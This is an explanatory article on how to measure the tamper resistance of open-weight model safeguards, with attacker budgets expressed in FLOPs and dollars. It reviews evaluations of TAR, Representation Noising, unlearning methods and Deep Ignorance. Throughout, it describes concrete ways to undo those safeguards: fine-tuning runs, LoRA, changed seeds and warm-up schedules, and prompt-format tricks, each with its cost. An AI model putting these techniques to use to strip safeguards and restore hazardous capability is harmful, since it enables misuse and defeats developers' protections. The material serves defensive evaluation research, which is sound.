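# Measuring how well open-weight AI safeguards resist tampering: attacker budgets counted in compute

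## What an attacker's compute budget is and how to count it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and change. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer who keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a version that turns out badly. Releasing the weights removes those options. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can disable a filter placed around the model, and that there is no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies they already have.

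The remaining safeguards are inside the model itself, and developers have tried three kinds. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in place. Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Data filtering removes the relevant material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker would probably have to do more work to restore missing knowledge than to undo refusal training, and the evidence that Casper and colleagues survey leans that way. Filtering out whole areas of science has given more durable protection than filtering meant to shape simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests.

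Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations after release. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, so that is the main subject here.

A claim of tamper resistance is incomplete unless it states how much compute the attacker can use, because no safeguard can withstand an unlimited amount. Even if a developer made the released weights useless for every harmful purpose, an attacker with enough hardware could train a new model from scratch on any data they liked. For this reason, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who will not use a significant fraction of the compute that went into pretraining, the long first training run on general text. Casper and colleagues put the breaking point much lower. In their view, enough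 fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and a defence can at most make the work onerous.

### The parts of a threat model

Security researchers describe the attacker they have in mind in a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain how to do this for adversarial examples. These are inputs, such as images with slightly altered pixels, that an attacker designs to make a model err. Their threat model covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, no experiment could contradict the claim that a defence works. For tampering, it helps to split capabilities into access and budget, so the threat model covers goals, knowledge, access and budget.

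Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, define the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. The second requirement is the utility constraint. An attacker who removes the refusals but leaves a model that writes gibberish has gained nothing, so an evaluator should not count the attack as a success. The constraint also applies to the defender, because a developer could otherwise get excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, as Tamirisa and colleagues observe.

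Access, for an open-weight model, is complete. The attacker can read and change every weight, and also chooses the data, the training objective, the optimiser and the number of updates. (A company that offers fine-tuning as a service is in a different position, since it can inspect the customer's data and control the later training.)

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. An evaluator must therefore adapt the attack to the defence. Running a standard attack with its default hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) is not enough, because those defaults were tuned against other defences.

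Setting the attacker's budget is the hard part, because compute has no natural limit. In work on images, the budget is usually the size of the alteration, which has a limit because a large enough change makes the picture show something else. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven defences against adversarial examples, dismisses artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand iterations, as meaningless. It argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

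Taken literally, that objection would rule out any compute budget. It applies only in part to open-weight models, where some limit is necessary. An attacker with unlimited compute still has to keep an altered image close to the original, whereas an attacker with unlimited compute and a set of weights wins by definition. But the objection does apply to limits that are low or arbitrary, and to any defence that multiplies a trivial amount of compute by ten and leaves it trivial. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit, but a reader cannot judge from the number of steps alone whether that amount of compute is trivial.

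### Counting the operations

A step is one update of the weights, computed on one batch of examples. Examples consist of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The easiest way to convert steps into a quantity that can be compared across experiments is to start with the computation needed to process one token.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOPs here count the total number of operations, although hardware makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. Almost all the computation in a language model consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token.

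Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the weights should change to reduce the error. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model for writing code, gives the reason why this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. At every layer the computer has to find two sets of gradients, which are measures of how the error responds to small changes. The gradients for the layer's weights make the update possible. The gradients for the layer's inputs carry the error signal back to the layer before. Each set takes about 2N FLOPs, and the total for full fine-tuning comes to

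2N (forward) + 2N (gradients for inputs) + 2N (gradients for weights) = 6N FLOPs per token.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the compute for a whole training run as C ≈ 6NBS, where N is the number of parameters, B the batch size in tokens and S the number of steps. N excludes the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, so using a model's advertised parameter count makes the estimate slightly rough. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, N should be the number of parameters active for one token. If the attacker uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and then learns from their scores, each token it writes adds roughly another 2N operations.

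The formula also leaves out part of attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. The omitted work grows with the length of the text. *CWM* puts it at 6SdL FLOPs per token, where S here is the sequence length, d is the width of the model's internal vectors and L is the number of layers. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, N is about 12Ld², so the omitted part divided by 6N is S/(12d). With a width of 4,096, this adds about 4 per cent for a sequence of 2,048 tokens and two thirds for a sequence of 32,768, so the short formula needs a correction at the longer length.

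Many attackers would not fine-tune the whole model. They could instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts the compute for one n × n weight matrix. Full fine-tuning needs 3n² multiply-add pairs per token: n² for the forward pass, n² for the input gradients and n² for the weight gradients. LoRA doesn't need the weight gradients for the original matrix, because that matrix never changes. It still needs the other 2n², because every token must pass forward through the frozen weights and the error signal must pass back through them to reach the added matrices in earlier layers. The added matrices need another 6nr, where r is their rank, a setting that determines their size. The total is 2n² + 6nr, slightly more than two thirds of 3n², or about 4N FLOPs per token for a model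 with N parameters.

For n = 4,096 and a rank of 16, the exact figure is 4.05 FLOPs per parameter. At rank 512 it rises to 5.5, and most of the saving is gone. Multiplying 6 by the number of *trained* parameters is an easy mistake. LoRA often trains well under one per cent of a model, so this would understate the attack's compute by a factor of more than a hundred.

LoRA mainly saves memory. Thinking Machines note that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, because the gradients and optimiser state have to be stored in memory, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. A FLOP count doesn't include this saving, which may matter more to an attacker with one rented machine than the third of the compute that LoRA also saves. In the same experiments, LoRA learned as much per step as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets,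 as long as it was applied to all layers.

### Why a step count says little

The number of tokens in a run is

tokens = steps × batch size × sequence length,

with the batch size in examples and the sequence length in tokens per example. Take 1,000 steps. With 8 examples to a batch and 512 tokens to an example, the model trains on 4.1 million tokens. With 64 examples of 2,048 tokens each, it trains on 131 million. Both runs are "1,000 steps of fine-tuning", and one of them uses 32 times the compute of the other.

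Pretraining batches are larger still. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens for most of their runs, so each step processed as much text as 128 steps of the smaller attack above.

Counts of training examples and training steps are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers put the state of the art at only several hundred steps. The gap may well reflect generous self-assessment, but 10,000 examples in batches of 32 make 313 steps, so some of it could come from the difference in units. We can't tell how much without the batch sizes. Tokens are a better unit, but two people may still count them differently. Zloczower and colleagues count only the tokens of the answers that the model learns to imitate, although the prompts also pass through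 the model and use compute. Multiplying the number of examples by the maximum sequence length overstates the count when most examples are shorter. Repeated passes over the same data use compute each time, so each pass counts in full.

### From FLOPs to dollars

Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on 131 million tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 131 million, or about 6.3 × 10^18 FLOPs. Calculating the cost also requires the processor's speed, the share of that speed that training achieves in practice, and the processor's rental price.

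We assume that Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor for AI, can do about 10^15 FLOPs per second in the number format usual in training, and that the run achieves 40 per cent of that. One processor then does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOPs in an hour, and the run takes 4.4 GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while a preliminary median across 36 advertised offers was $3.53. At the transaction price, the attack costs about $12.

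| | 1,000 steps, batch 8, 512 tokens | 1,000 steps, batch 64, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4.1 million | 131 million |
| FLOPs, full fine-tuning | 2.0 × 10^17 | 6.3 × 10^18 |
| FLOPs, LoRA | 1.3 × 10^17 | 4.2 × 10^18 |
| GPU-hours, full fine-tuning | 0.14 | 4.4 |
| Cost, full fine-tuning | $0.37 | $12 |
| Cost, LoRA | $0.25 | $8 |

These figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the cost grows in proportion to model size. The larger run would cost about $105 on a model with 70 billion parameters. If the attacker's software is inefficient and reaches 20 per cent of the hardware's peak speed instead of 40, every dollar figure doubles.

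Dollar prices also go out of date. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year rental contracts for the H100 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Contract prices are not exactly comparable with open-market hourly prices, but at hourly rates from $1.70 to the advertised $3.53, the same 4.4 hours cost between $7 and $15. The FLOPs stay the same, which is the main reason to state a budget in FLOPs and treat the dollar figure as a dated conversion.

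Casper and colleagues say that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The $12 estimate above is consistent with their cost figure, but it covers only one successful run by someone who already has the data and knows which settings to use. It leaves out the search cost, which is the price of the compute used in trial runs before the successful one. Twenty failed runs of the same size would raise the total to about $250.

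### What an evaluator can report

An evaluation needs one number for harm and another for general capability, and three measures recur in the experiments that follow.

- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. They test expert knowledge close to the hazardous kind, not the hazardous knowledge itself, and random guessing scores 25 per cent.
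- StrongREJECT uses a language model as a judge, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request.
- MMLU is a question-answering test across 57 subjects, and evaluators use it to check the utility constraint.

WMDP suits unlearning and data filtering, where the question is whether the knowledge has come back. StrongREJECT suits refusal training.

Let H(c) be the greatest harmfulness that any attack using at most c compute can produce while the model keeps a stated level of capability. An evaluator can report success at a fixed budget, which is H at one value of c, or the smallest c that reaches a fixed level of harmfulness, which is the cost to recover. The evaluator can also plot H over a range of compute budgets, with capability beside it, to give a cost curve, as Zloczower and colleagues did. Carlini and colleagues describe the same choices for adversarial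 examples, where one can measure the worst error within a given size of alteration, the smallest alteration that fools the model, or the success rate as the permitted alteration grows.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of defences. For example, one defence might hold harmfulness at zero up to $10 of compute and collapse completely at $12, while another lets it rise to 0.2 by $10 and then keeps it there up to $1,000. A test at $10 favours the first, but the cost of reaching 0.5 favours the second by a factor of at least eighty. Only the full curve of harmfulness against compute shows both results, and it is the most expensive to measure. Of the two single numbers, the cost of reaching a given harmfulness seems more natural for open weights, because every safeguard fails at some budget. Carlini and colleagues similarly advise that tests of unbounded attacks report how large an alteration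 the attack needed, not how often it succeeded.

None of these can be measured exactly, because nobody can try every attack. An experiment reports only the best result among the attacks that were run, so measured harmfulness is a lower bound on H, and the compute measured for recovery is an upper bound on the compute actually needed. Better attackers can only make a defence look worse. A published figure such as "resists up to 10^18 FLOPs" means that the testers did not find a successful attack that used less compute.

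### Two yardsticks and a check

An attack's FLOP count needs a baseline, and the nearest one is the same attack on an undefended copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a similar model without the defence to verify that the attack works at all; if it fails there too, its failure against the defended model is no evidence of protection. Zloczower and colleagues use an undefended model as a reference for how much the defence achieves. If the attacker reaches a given level of harmfulness for $4 without the defence and for $12 with it, the defence has added $8, or a factor of three. A careful evaluator reports both figures, because the factor alone sounds more impressive than the $8 increase.

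The upper end of the scale is the compute used for pretraining. If the 8-billion-parameter model had been trained on 10 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a current model, pretraining would have taken 4.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, or about $900,000 at the speed and price assumed above. The parameter count cancels out, so full fine-tuning's share of pretraining compute is the ratio of the token counts, 131 million to 10 trillion, or 0.0013 per cent. LoRA takes two thirds of that.

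Stating an attacker's budget as a share of the compute used to train the model makes budgets comparable between models of different sizes. The full training compute is an upper limit, but few attackers would need to come close to it, because someone who wants help with one subject does not need to train a general model from scratch. If another developer has released an equally capable model without safeguards, the attacker can download that model and needs no compute for training.

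Whatever the scale, readers need some sign that the evaluator did not stop the attack too early. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and verifying that the attack succeeds no more often than before. If it succeeds more often, the reported robustness partly reflects where the evaluator stopped. Zloczower and colleagues apply this check to fine-tuning and repeat the argument for it, that hardly any realistic attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. In the example above, going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 costs another $12.

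Doubling the number of attack steps to check whether success still rises has a somewhat different meaning for weights than for images. An attack on an image searches for the best alteration within a fixed limit, so it should eventually converge, and a success rate that has stopped rising is a sign that the search is complete. Fine-tuning has no fixed limit. Each further step can carry the model further from where the developer left it, and a flat stretch between 1,000 and 2,000 steps does not rule out a rise at 20,000. For tampering, the check is useful mainly for the size of the increase, which gives the local slope of the curve of attack success against compute. A failed check does not refute a defence whose developers claimed resistance only up to 1,000 steps. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack from outside the stated threat model may show that a defence has little practical use,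 but does not break the claim. They also advise extending the curve until the attack succeeds every time. With weights, the corresponding endpoint is the harmfulness of the undefended model under the same attack. If an attack never reaches that level, however much compute the evaluator uses, the defence may be excellent or the attack may be badly tuned.

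## The TAR safeguard: a compute limit written as 500 steps

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a method for training safeguards to survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues released it in August 2024 and tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. In their main experiments, which are about unlearning, the defended model should score no better than random guessing on the WMDP questions about biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity, and an attacker should not be able to raise that score much by fine-tuning.

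Tamirisa and colleagues call their attacker "compute-bounded" and give two limits, a significant fraction of the pretraining compute and, as an example, 500 steps of fine-tuning. The second is far smaller than the first. Much of the later dispute about TAR concerns attacks that fall between these limits and choices that a step count doesn't specify.

### Training against simulated attacks

TAR starts with an ordinary, fragile safeguard, which for unlearning is a method Tamirisa and colleagues call Random Mapping. Training pushes the model's internal activations for each token of hazardous text (the forget set) towards a fixed random vector, while the model keeps learning to predict the next token on other text (the retain set). Random Mapping alone lowers biosecurity accuracy to 27.3 per cent, close to the 25 per cent of random guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raise it to 61.6 per cent on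 average.

The main stage trains the model on what would happen if somebody attacked it. It has 750 rounds, and each round goes as follows:

1. Starting from the current weights, the training program runs a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps.
2. At regular points along the attack, it computes a "tamper-resistance loss" on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not seen. The loss is low if the attacked model still cannot predict that text.
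3. It returns to the weights from before the attack and changes them in the direction that lowers this loss, while another term keeps general ability in place.

In symbols, the defender looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, E is the average over those attacks, and the two λs determine how much general ability the defender gives up for resistance. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised λ_TR from 1 to 4, average post-attack biosecurity accuracy fell from 39.9 to 35.2 per cent, but accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects also fell, from 62.5 to 54.7 per cent.

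TAR treats the attack's total change to the weights as a constant, so it can use the gradient at the attacked weights as the gradient for the original ones. Calculating the change to θ exactly would require tracing how a small shift in the starting weights alters all 64 updates, which would take far too much compute for a model of this size.

The choice of loss mattered a great deal. Earlier work tried to maximise the attacker's training loss, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model trained this way raises that loss for the first few simulated steps and leaves it low afterwards. They instead maximised entropy, which is highest when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over its whole vocabulary. The defence then eventually held at all 64 steps.

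This objective rewards resistance only up to step 64. Any protection beyond that is generalisation, and its extent has to be measured by experiment. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps. In every case the attacker's loss plateaued at a high level and then dropped. Versions trained against longer simulated attacks had a higher plateau and a later drop.

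"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" counts it as an advantage that a defender can increase resistance by using more compute. But an attacker can also add steps, and needs much less compute to do so. The defender's 750 rounds of 64 simulated steps total 48,000 steps, as much fine-tuning as 96 attacks of 500 steps at the same batch size, not counting the extra gradients that the defence needs. Doubling the length of the simulated attacks takes the defender another 48,000 steps, while an attacker needs only 500 more to go from 500 steps to 1,000.

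Resistance also depends on the kinds of attack that the defender simulates. An early version of TAR failed against 500-step attacks that combine hazardous and harmless text in two phases, which raised the model's biosecurity accuracy to 58.7 per cent. After the developers added a 64-step attack of this type to training, the same 500-step attacks raised accuracy to only 29.7 per cent. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that they can patch weaknesses one at a time, but it is equally evidence that the defence may fail against attacks the developers have not simulated.

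### The red team's budget in FLOPs

In the February 2025 revision of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report 26 attacks on the biosecurity safeguard and 24 on each of the other two. Every attack runs for 500 steps. For biosecurity, 22 of the 26 use batches of 64 examples, two use 32 and two use 128. The attacks also differ in optimiser, learning rate and how it changes during the run, data, and whether the attacker fine-tunes all the weights or uses LoRA. The testers ran each attack three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

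| WMDP subject | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Four other unlearning methods after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 to 66.0 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 to 47.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 to 42.2 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers, and those after attacks are averages over all the attacks. By this measure, TAR resisted tampering far better than the alternatives, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A version of TAR for refusal training was much less effective. After five attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

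An evaluator who wants to estimate H(c) should report the maximum over attacks rather than the average, because a real attacker would use the attack that works. The average can hide a complete failure. If two of the 26 attacks had restored the full 70.5 per cent and the other 24 had reached 32.3 per cent, the average would still be 35.2 per cent. This is close to what happened, since Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance to LoRA varies, and only two of the 26 attacks use LoRA.

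At the largest batch size, 128 examples, an attack of 500 steps processes 64,000 examples. Tamirisa and colleagues state a limit of 256 tokens per example for some of their data, but not for the data used in these attacks. If the same limit applies, the attack processes 16.4 million tokens and takes 6 × 8 billion × 16.4 million, or 7.9 × 10^17 FLOPs.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) got nearly the same result by measurement. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they repeated several of the attacks and counted the operations with a software profiler. They measured 8.9 × 10^17 FLOPs for 1,000 steps with batches of 64, which is again 64,000 examples of the same hazardous text. They describe their figures as approximate, reliable to the order of magnitude.

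The attack with the largest batch probably didn't use the most compute. Two of the 26 attacks fine-tune only on the retain set. Qi and colleagues measured 2.5 × 10^18 FLOPs for 1,000 steps on that data, again with batches of 64, so 500 steps would take about 1.3 × 10^18. The figure is presumably this high because the texts are longer. The attacks that use the least compute, with batches of 32, come to 2.2 × 10^17 by the same method. So the red team's "500 steps" covers budgets that differ by a factor of almost six.

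Meta says it trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model took roughly 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. The most compute-intensive attack used less than two millionths of that. At the speed and price assumed in the previous section, this attack takes 52 minutes on one H100 and costs about $2.40. A typical attack, with batches of 64 on hazardous text, takes under 20 minutes and costs 85 cents.

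If a "significant fraction" of pretraining begins at one per cent, an attacker who stays just below that level can still use more than 5,000 times the compute of the red team's largest attack. Running all 26 attacks in the biosecurity red team three times each would cost only about $80, so an attacker could afford to try them all and keep the best result.

### Repeating the attacks with small changes

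Qi and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, tested how much such results depend on details of the evaluation. Besides TAR, they examined Representation Noising, a defence that Domenic Rosati and colleagues published in 2024. It trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. Rosati and colleagues reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained this way, still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They also noted that high learning rates could break the defence. Qi and colleagues mostly used attack settings that the two teams had claimed their defences could withstand.

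Their cost estimates for Representation Noising show why step counts are a poor measure of compute. The original test with 10,000 examples used batches of 4, so it ran for 2,500 steps, but it took only 9.0 × 10^16 FLOPs, at an estimated cost of 17 cents. That is about a tenth of the compute of 1,000 steps against TAR.

**Seed.** The original code for testing Representation Noising presented the training examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

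They repeated three attacks on TAR in the same way, each for 1,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported two of the three as complete failures and the third as a partial success, at about 45 per cent on the biosecurity questions. With five seeds, the best run of each attack scored above 60 per cent.

Qi and colleagues then replaced each team's own fine-tuning code with a standard Hugging Face trainer. With this change, the attack on Representation Noising succeeded consistently and made the model as harmful as the undefended one. One difference was that the original code had also trained the model to predict padding, the filler that brings short examples up to a common length. Attacks on TAR also became more stable.

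Fine-tuning often begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. One of the original attacks on TAR used a 30-step warm-up followed by a constant learning rate, and it sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues changed the schedule to a 100-step warm-up followed by a decaying learning rate, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

Qi and colleagues chose this change after looking at why the original attack failed. In the first few steps, the gradients on a TAR model are extremely large. The resulting updates seem to damage the model, and the attacker's loss jumps. With a gentler start, the loss falls smoothly instead. They suspect that TAR relies on this early instability. If they are right, much of the resistance that Tamirisa and colleagues measured over hundreds of steps came from damage done in the first few, and a longer attack with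 the same settings might not have been the most informative test.

The testers raised the first released TAR model's accuracy on the WMDP questions from about 25 per cent to above 45 per cent without fine-tuning it. They put the questions into Llama 3's conversation format, let the model answer in its own words, and had people or GPT-4o identify the chosen option. Adding only the usual beginning-of-text marker raised accuracy from 24.0 to 39.8 per cent. This "attack" used no training compute, and it shows that the knowledge was still in the model.

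If a model has lost hazardous knowledge, fine-tuning it on text without that knowledge should not bring it back. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR on its own retain set and recovered most of the lost biosecurity accuracy. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks because Tamirisa and colleagues drew the retain set from a collection of biology-related text and removed only what a classifier labelled as cell biology. The result for Representation Noising is cleaner. A hundred harmless examples, repeated 25 times, restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. The runs took about 50 steps and 3.1 to 4.2 × 10^16 FLOPs, less than half the compute of the original 2,500-step test.

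For TAR, all the fine-tuning runs have 1,000 steps, and the baseline is full fine-tuning on hazardous text in batches of 64.

| Change | Compute per run, in FLOPs | Result on the biosecurity questions |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | 8.9 × 10^17, unchanged | Best of five runs above 60 per cent |
| Standard trainer | Same run settings | More stable and generally more successful |
| Longer warm-up, then decay | 8.8 × 10^17, practically unchanged | Consistent recovery of most of the accuracy |
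| LoRA in place of full fine-tuning | 7.1 × 10^17, a fifth less | Safeguard largely broken |
| Retain set in place of hazardous text | 2.5 × 10^18, 2.8 times as much | Most of the accuracy recovered |
| Different prompt, first TAR model only | No fine-tuning | Above 45 per cent |

Qi and colleagues say that their new settings add no noticeable compute. This is true of the schedule but not of the retain set, which by their own measurements took 2.8 times the compute for the same number of steps and the same batch size. A budget in FLOPs would have reflected this difference. LoRA used less compute than full fine-tuning and still did more damage, so any compute limit high enough for full fine-tuning would also have allowed LoRA.

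A compute limit does not distinguish between seeds, trainers or schedules. At about 8.8 × 10^17 FLOPs, attacks on the same model ended with accuracy anywhere from near random guessing to above 60 per cent. A statement that TAR "resists 8.8 × 10^17 FLOPs" would have been true of only some runs. The limit determines which attacks are allowed, but the evaluator still has to search among them for the best one.

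Trying five seeds takes five runs, which in this case use about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOPs and cost about $8.50. The search cost therefore hardly matters in practice, though it would matter more if a defence made each run expensive.

### The correction and the retrained model

The TAR team corrected its work twice. In October 2024, independently of Qi and colleagues, it released a model retrained on cleaned data with the same method and settings. The instruction data in the original retain set had contained a good deal of biology, so the training had been protecting some of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the change of prompt no longer affected the new model's accuracy, which stayed between 24 and 28 per cent across the formats they compared. Their results for the seeds, the trainer and the schedule come from this corrected model.

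When Qi and colleagues asked the retrained TAR model 100 harmless questions about biology, such as what microbiology is, it often replied with gibberish. They measured fluency with perplexity, which is higher when another language model (here GPT-2) assigns a text lower probability. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model's answers, 5.0 for the first TAR model's and 16.4 for the retrained model's.

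The retrained model lost more general ability than its MMLU score indicated. It scored 55.0 per cent on MMLU, about 11 points below the undefended model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written answers, its score fell from 74.4 per cent to 4.8. On HumanEval, a programming test, it fell from 54.7 to 21.1. MMLU is multiple-choice, so the model only has to pick the right letter, and the test can miss a loss of coherent writing. The TAR models also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original model did. On one benchmark, the original fulfilled 22.2 per cent of harmful requests, the retrained model 32.2 per cent and the first TAR model 58.3 per cent.

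In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accept the finding about seeds and trace it to a Hugging Face library that had replaced the seeds they set with a default one. As a result, the test attacks presented their data in orders already used in TAR's training, which made the original test easier than it appeared. After fixing this, they ran a 1,000-step attack five times. The attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run, and after that the runs diverged.

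According to Qi and colleagues, the original TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps and reported 28 test attacks. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports 26 attacks of 500 steps each. Tamirisa and colleagues stress that 500 steps is still far more than the 64 used in training, and that TAR resisted nearly all of these attacks, regardless of the random seed.

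That defence is partly fair. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, which was well inside the original claim but is outside the revised one, so their results do not refute the revised paper's claim about 500 steps. But the revised red-team tests do not include the schedule that Qi and colleagues found most reliable, and their longest warm-up is still 30 steps. Neither team reports whether that schedule would also succeed within 500 steps. The 500-step boundary is also hard to defend as a limit on a real attacker, because going from 500 steps to 1,000 costs only 85 cents.

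Tamirisa and colleagues observe that when an attack on TAR fails to restore the hazardous knowledge, the attacked model usually loses its general ability too. They consider this an acceptable defence because it's the attacker's job to keep the model working, which is correct under the utility constraint. But honest users may ruin the model by accident if their fine-tuning data includes some of the restricted material. With clean data the risk seems small. After fine-tuning on economics texts, TAR's accuracy on economics questions rose by 5 points, and its biosecurity accuracy rose by only 2.

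### Unlearning undone in a few steps

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods, including TAR and Representation Noising, to the biosecurity knowledge of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of each model during training and added the retrained TAR model, for a total of 65 models. Their attacks included adversarial prompts, changes to internal activations and nine kinds of brief fine-tuning.

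They report that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo the leading unlearning methods, although four of the nine fine-tuning attacks in their table of settings run for 25 or 50 steps. Even the shortest attack, a single step on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Across the methods that had kept the model useful, the best attacks recovered more than 30 points.

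With at most 512 tokens per example, that one step takes no more than 1.6 × 10^15 FLOPs, or about four seconds on an H100. The largest of the nine attacks takes about 10^16 FLOPs and costs 2 cents. Tests with budgets this small can show that a safeguard is weak, but they provide very little information about a strong one, which limits what can be concluded from the TAR result.

TAR was the exception in this comparison. Only one of the nine attacks raised its biosecurity accuracy by more than 10 points. But none of the nine used more than about a fortieth of the compute of a typical attack by TAR's own red team, and none had more than 50 steps, so resisting eight of them adds almost nothing to what Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported. (Eight of the nine TAR models in the comparison were the testers' own, trained against simulated attacks of only 16 steps.)

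More damaging for TAR was the loss of general ability. Che and colleagues combine the removal of hazardous knowledge and the loss of usefulness in one score:

(fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (fall in WMDP accuracy that would reach random guessing).

The overall score is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for the undefended model. Half the weight for general ability goes to MT-Bench, a test with open-ended questions that penalises incoherent writing. TAR scored 0.12 out of 1 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the undefended model, and 0.09 overall. The best method, Representation Rerouting, scored 0.96 overall, but fine-tuning raised its biosecurity accuracy from 26 per cent back to 66. Che and colleagues conclude that TAR's resistance is unremarkable, because the model has so little ability left to protect. Qi and colleagues had found a much smaller drop on MT-Bench for the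 retrained model, from 6.8 to 5.3 out of 10 with the more favourable of two prompt formats, so the size of the loss depends on the model version and the prompt.

All of these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and every TAR model in them is based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers have since included TAR in TamperBench, a broader benchmark of tampering attacks that a later section covers.

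## Deep Ignorance: filtered training data tested with 300 million tokens

TAR and the other unlearning methods start from a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained models from scratch. They then attacked these models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, while TAR's red team used 500 steps. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute.

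### The models and the filters

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as Pythia, an older family of open research models. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer text. This is little training by current standards. They stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, the biosecurity part of WMDP, and spent the rest of their compute on filtering experiments. They did not separately train the models as chatbots.

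Deep Ignorance built its filter by having Llama 3.3 70B extract terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 papers in WMDP's collection of hazardous biology. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained. The filter flags any document that contains two or more of them. The strong version removes every flagged document, which came to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 per cent in the final one. The weak version does the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small language model trained as a classifier checks the flagged documents and restores the harmless ones, so only 5.0 per cent are removed.

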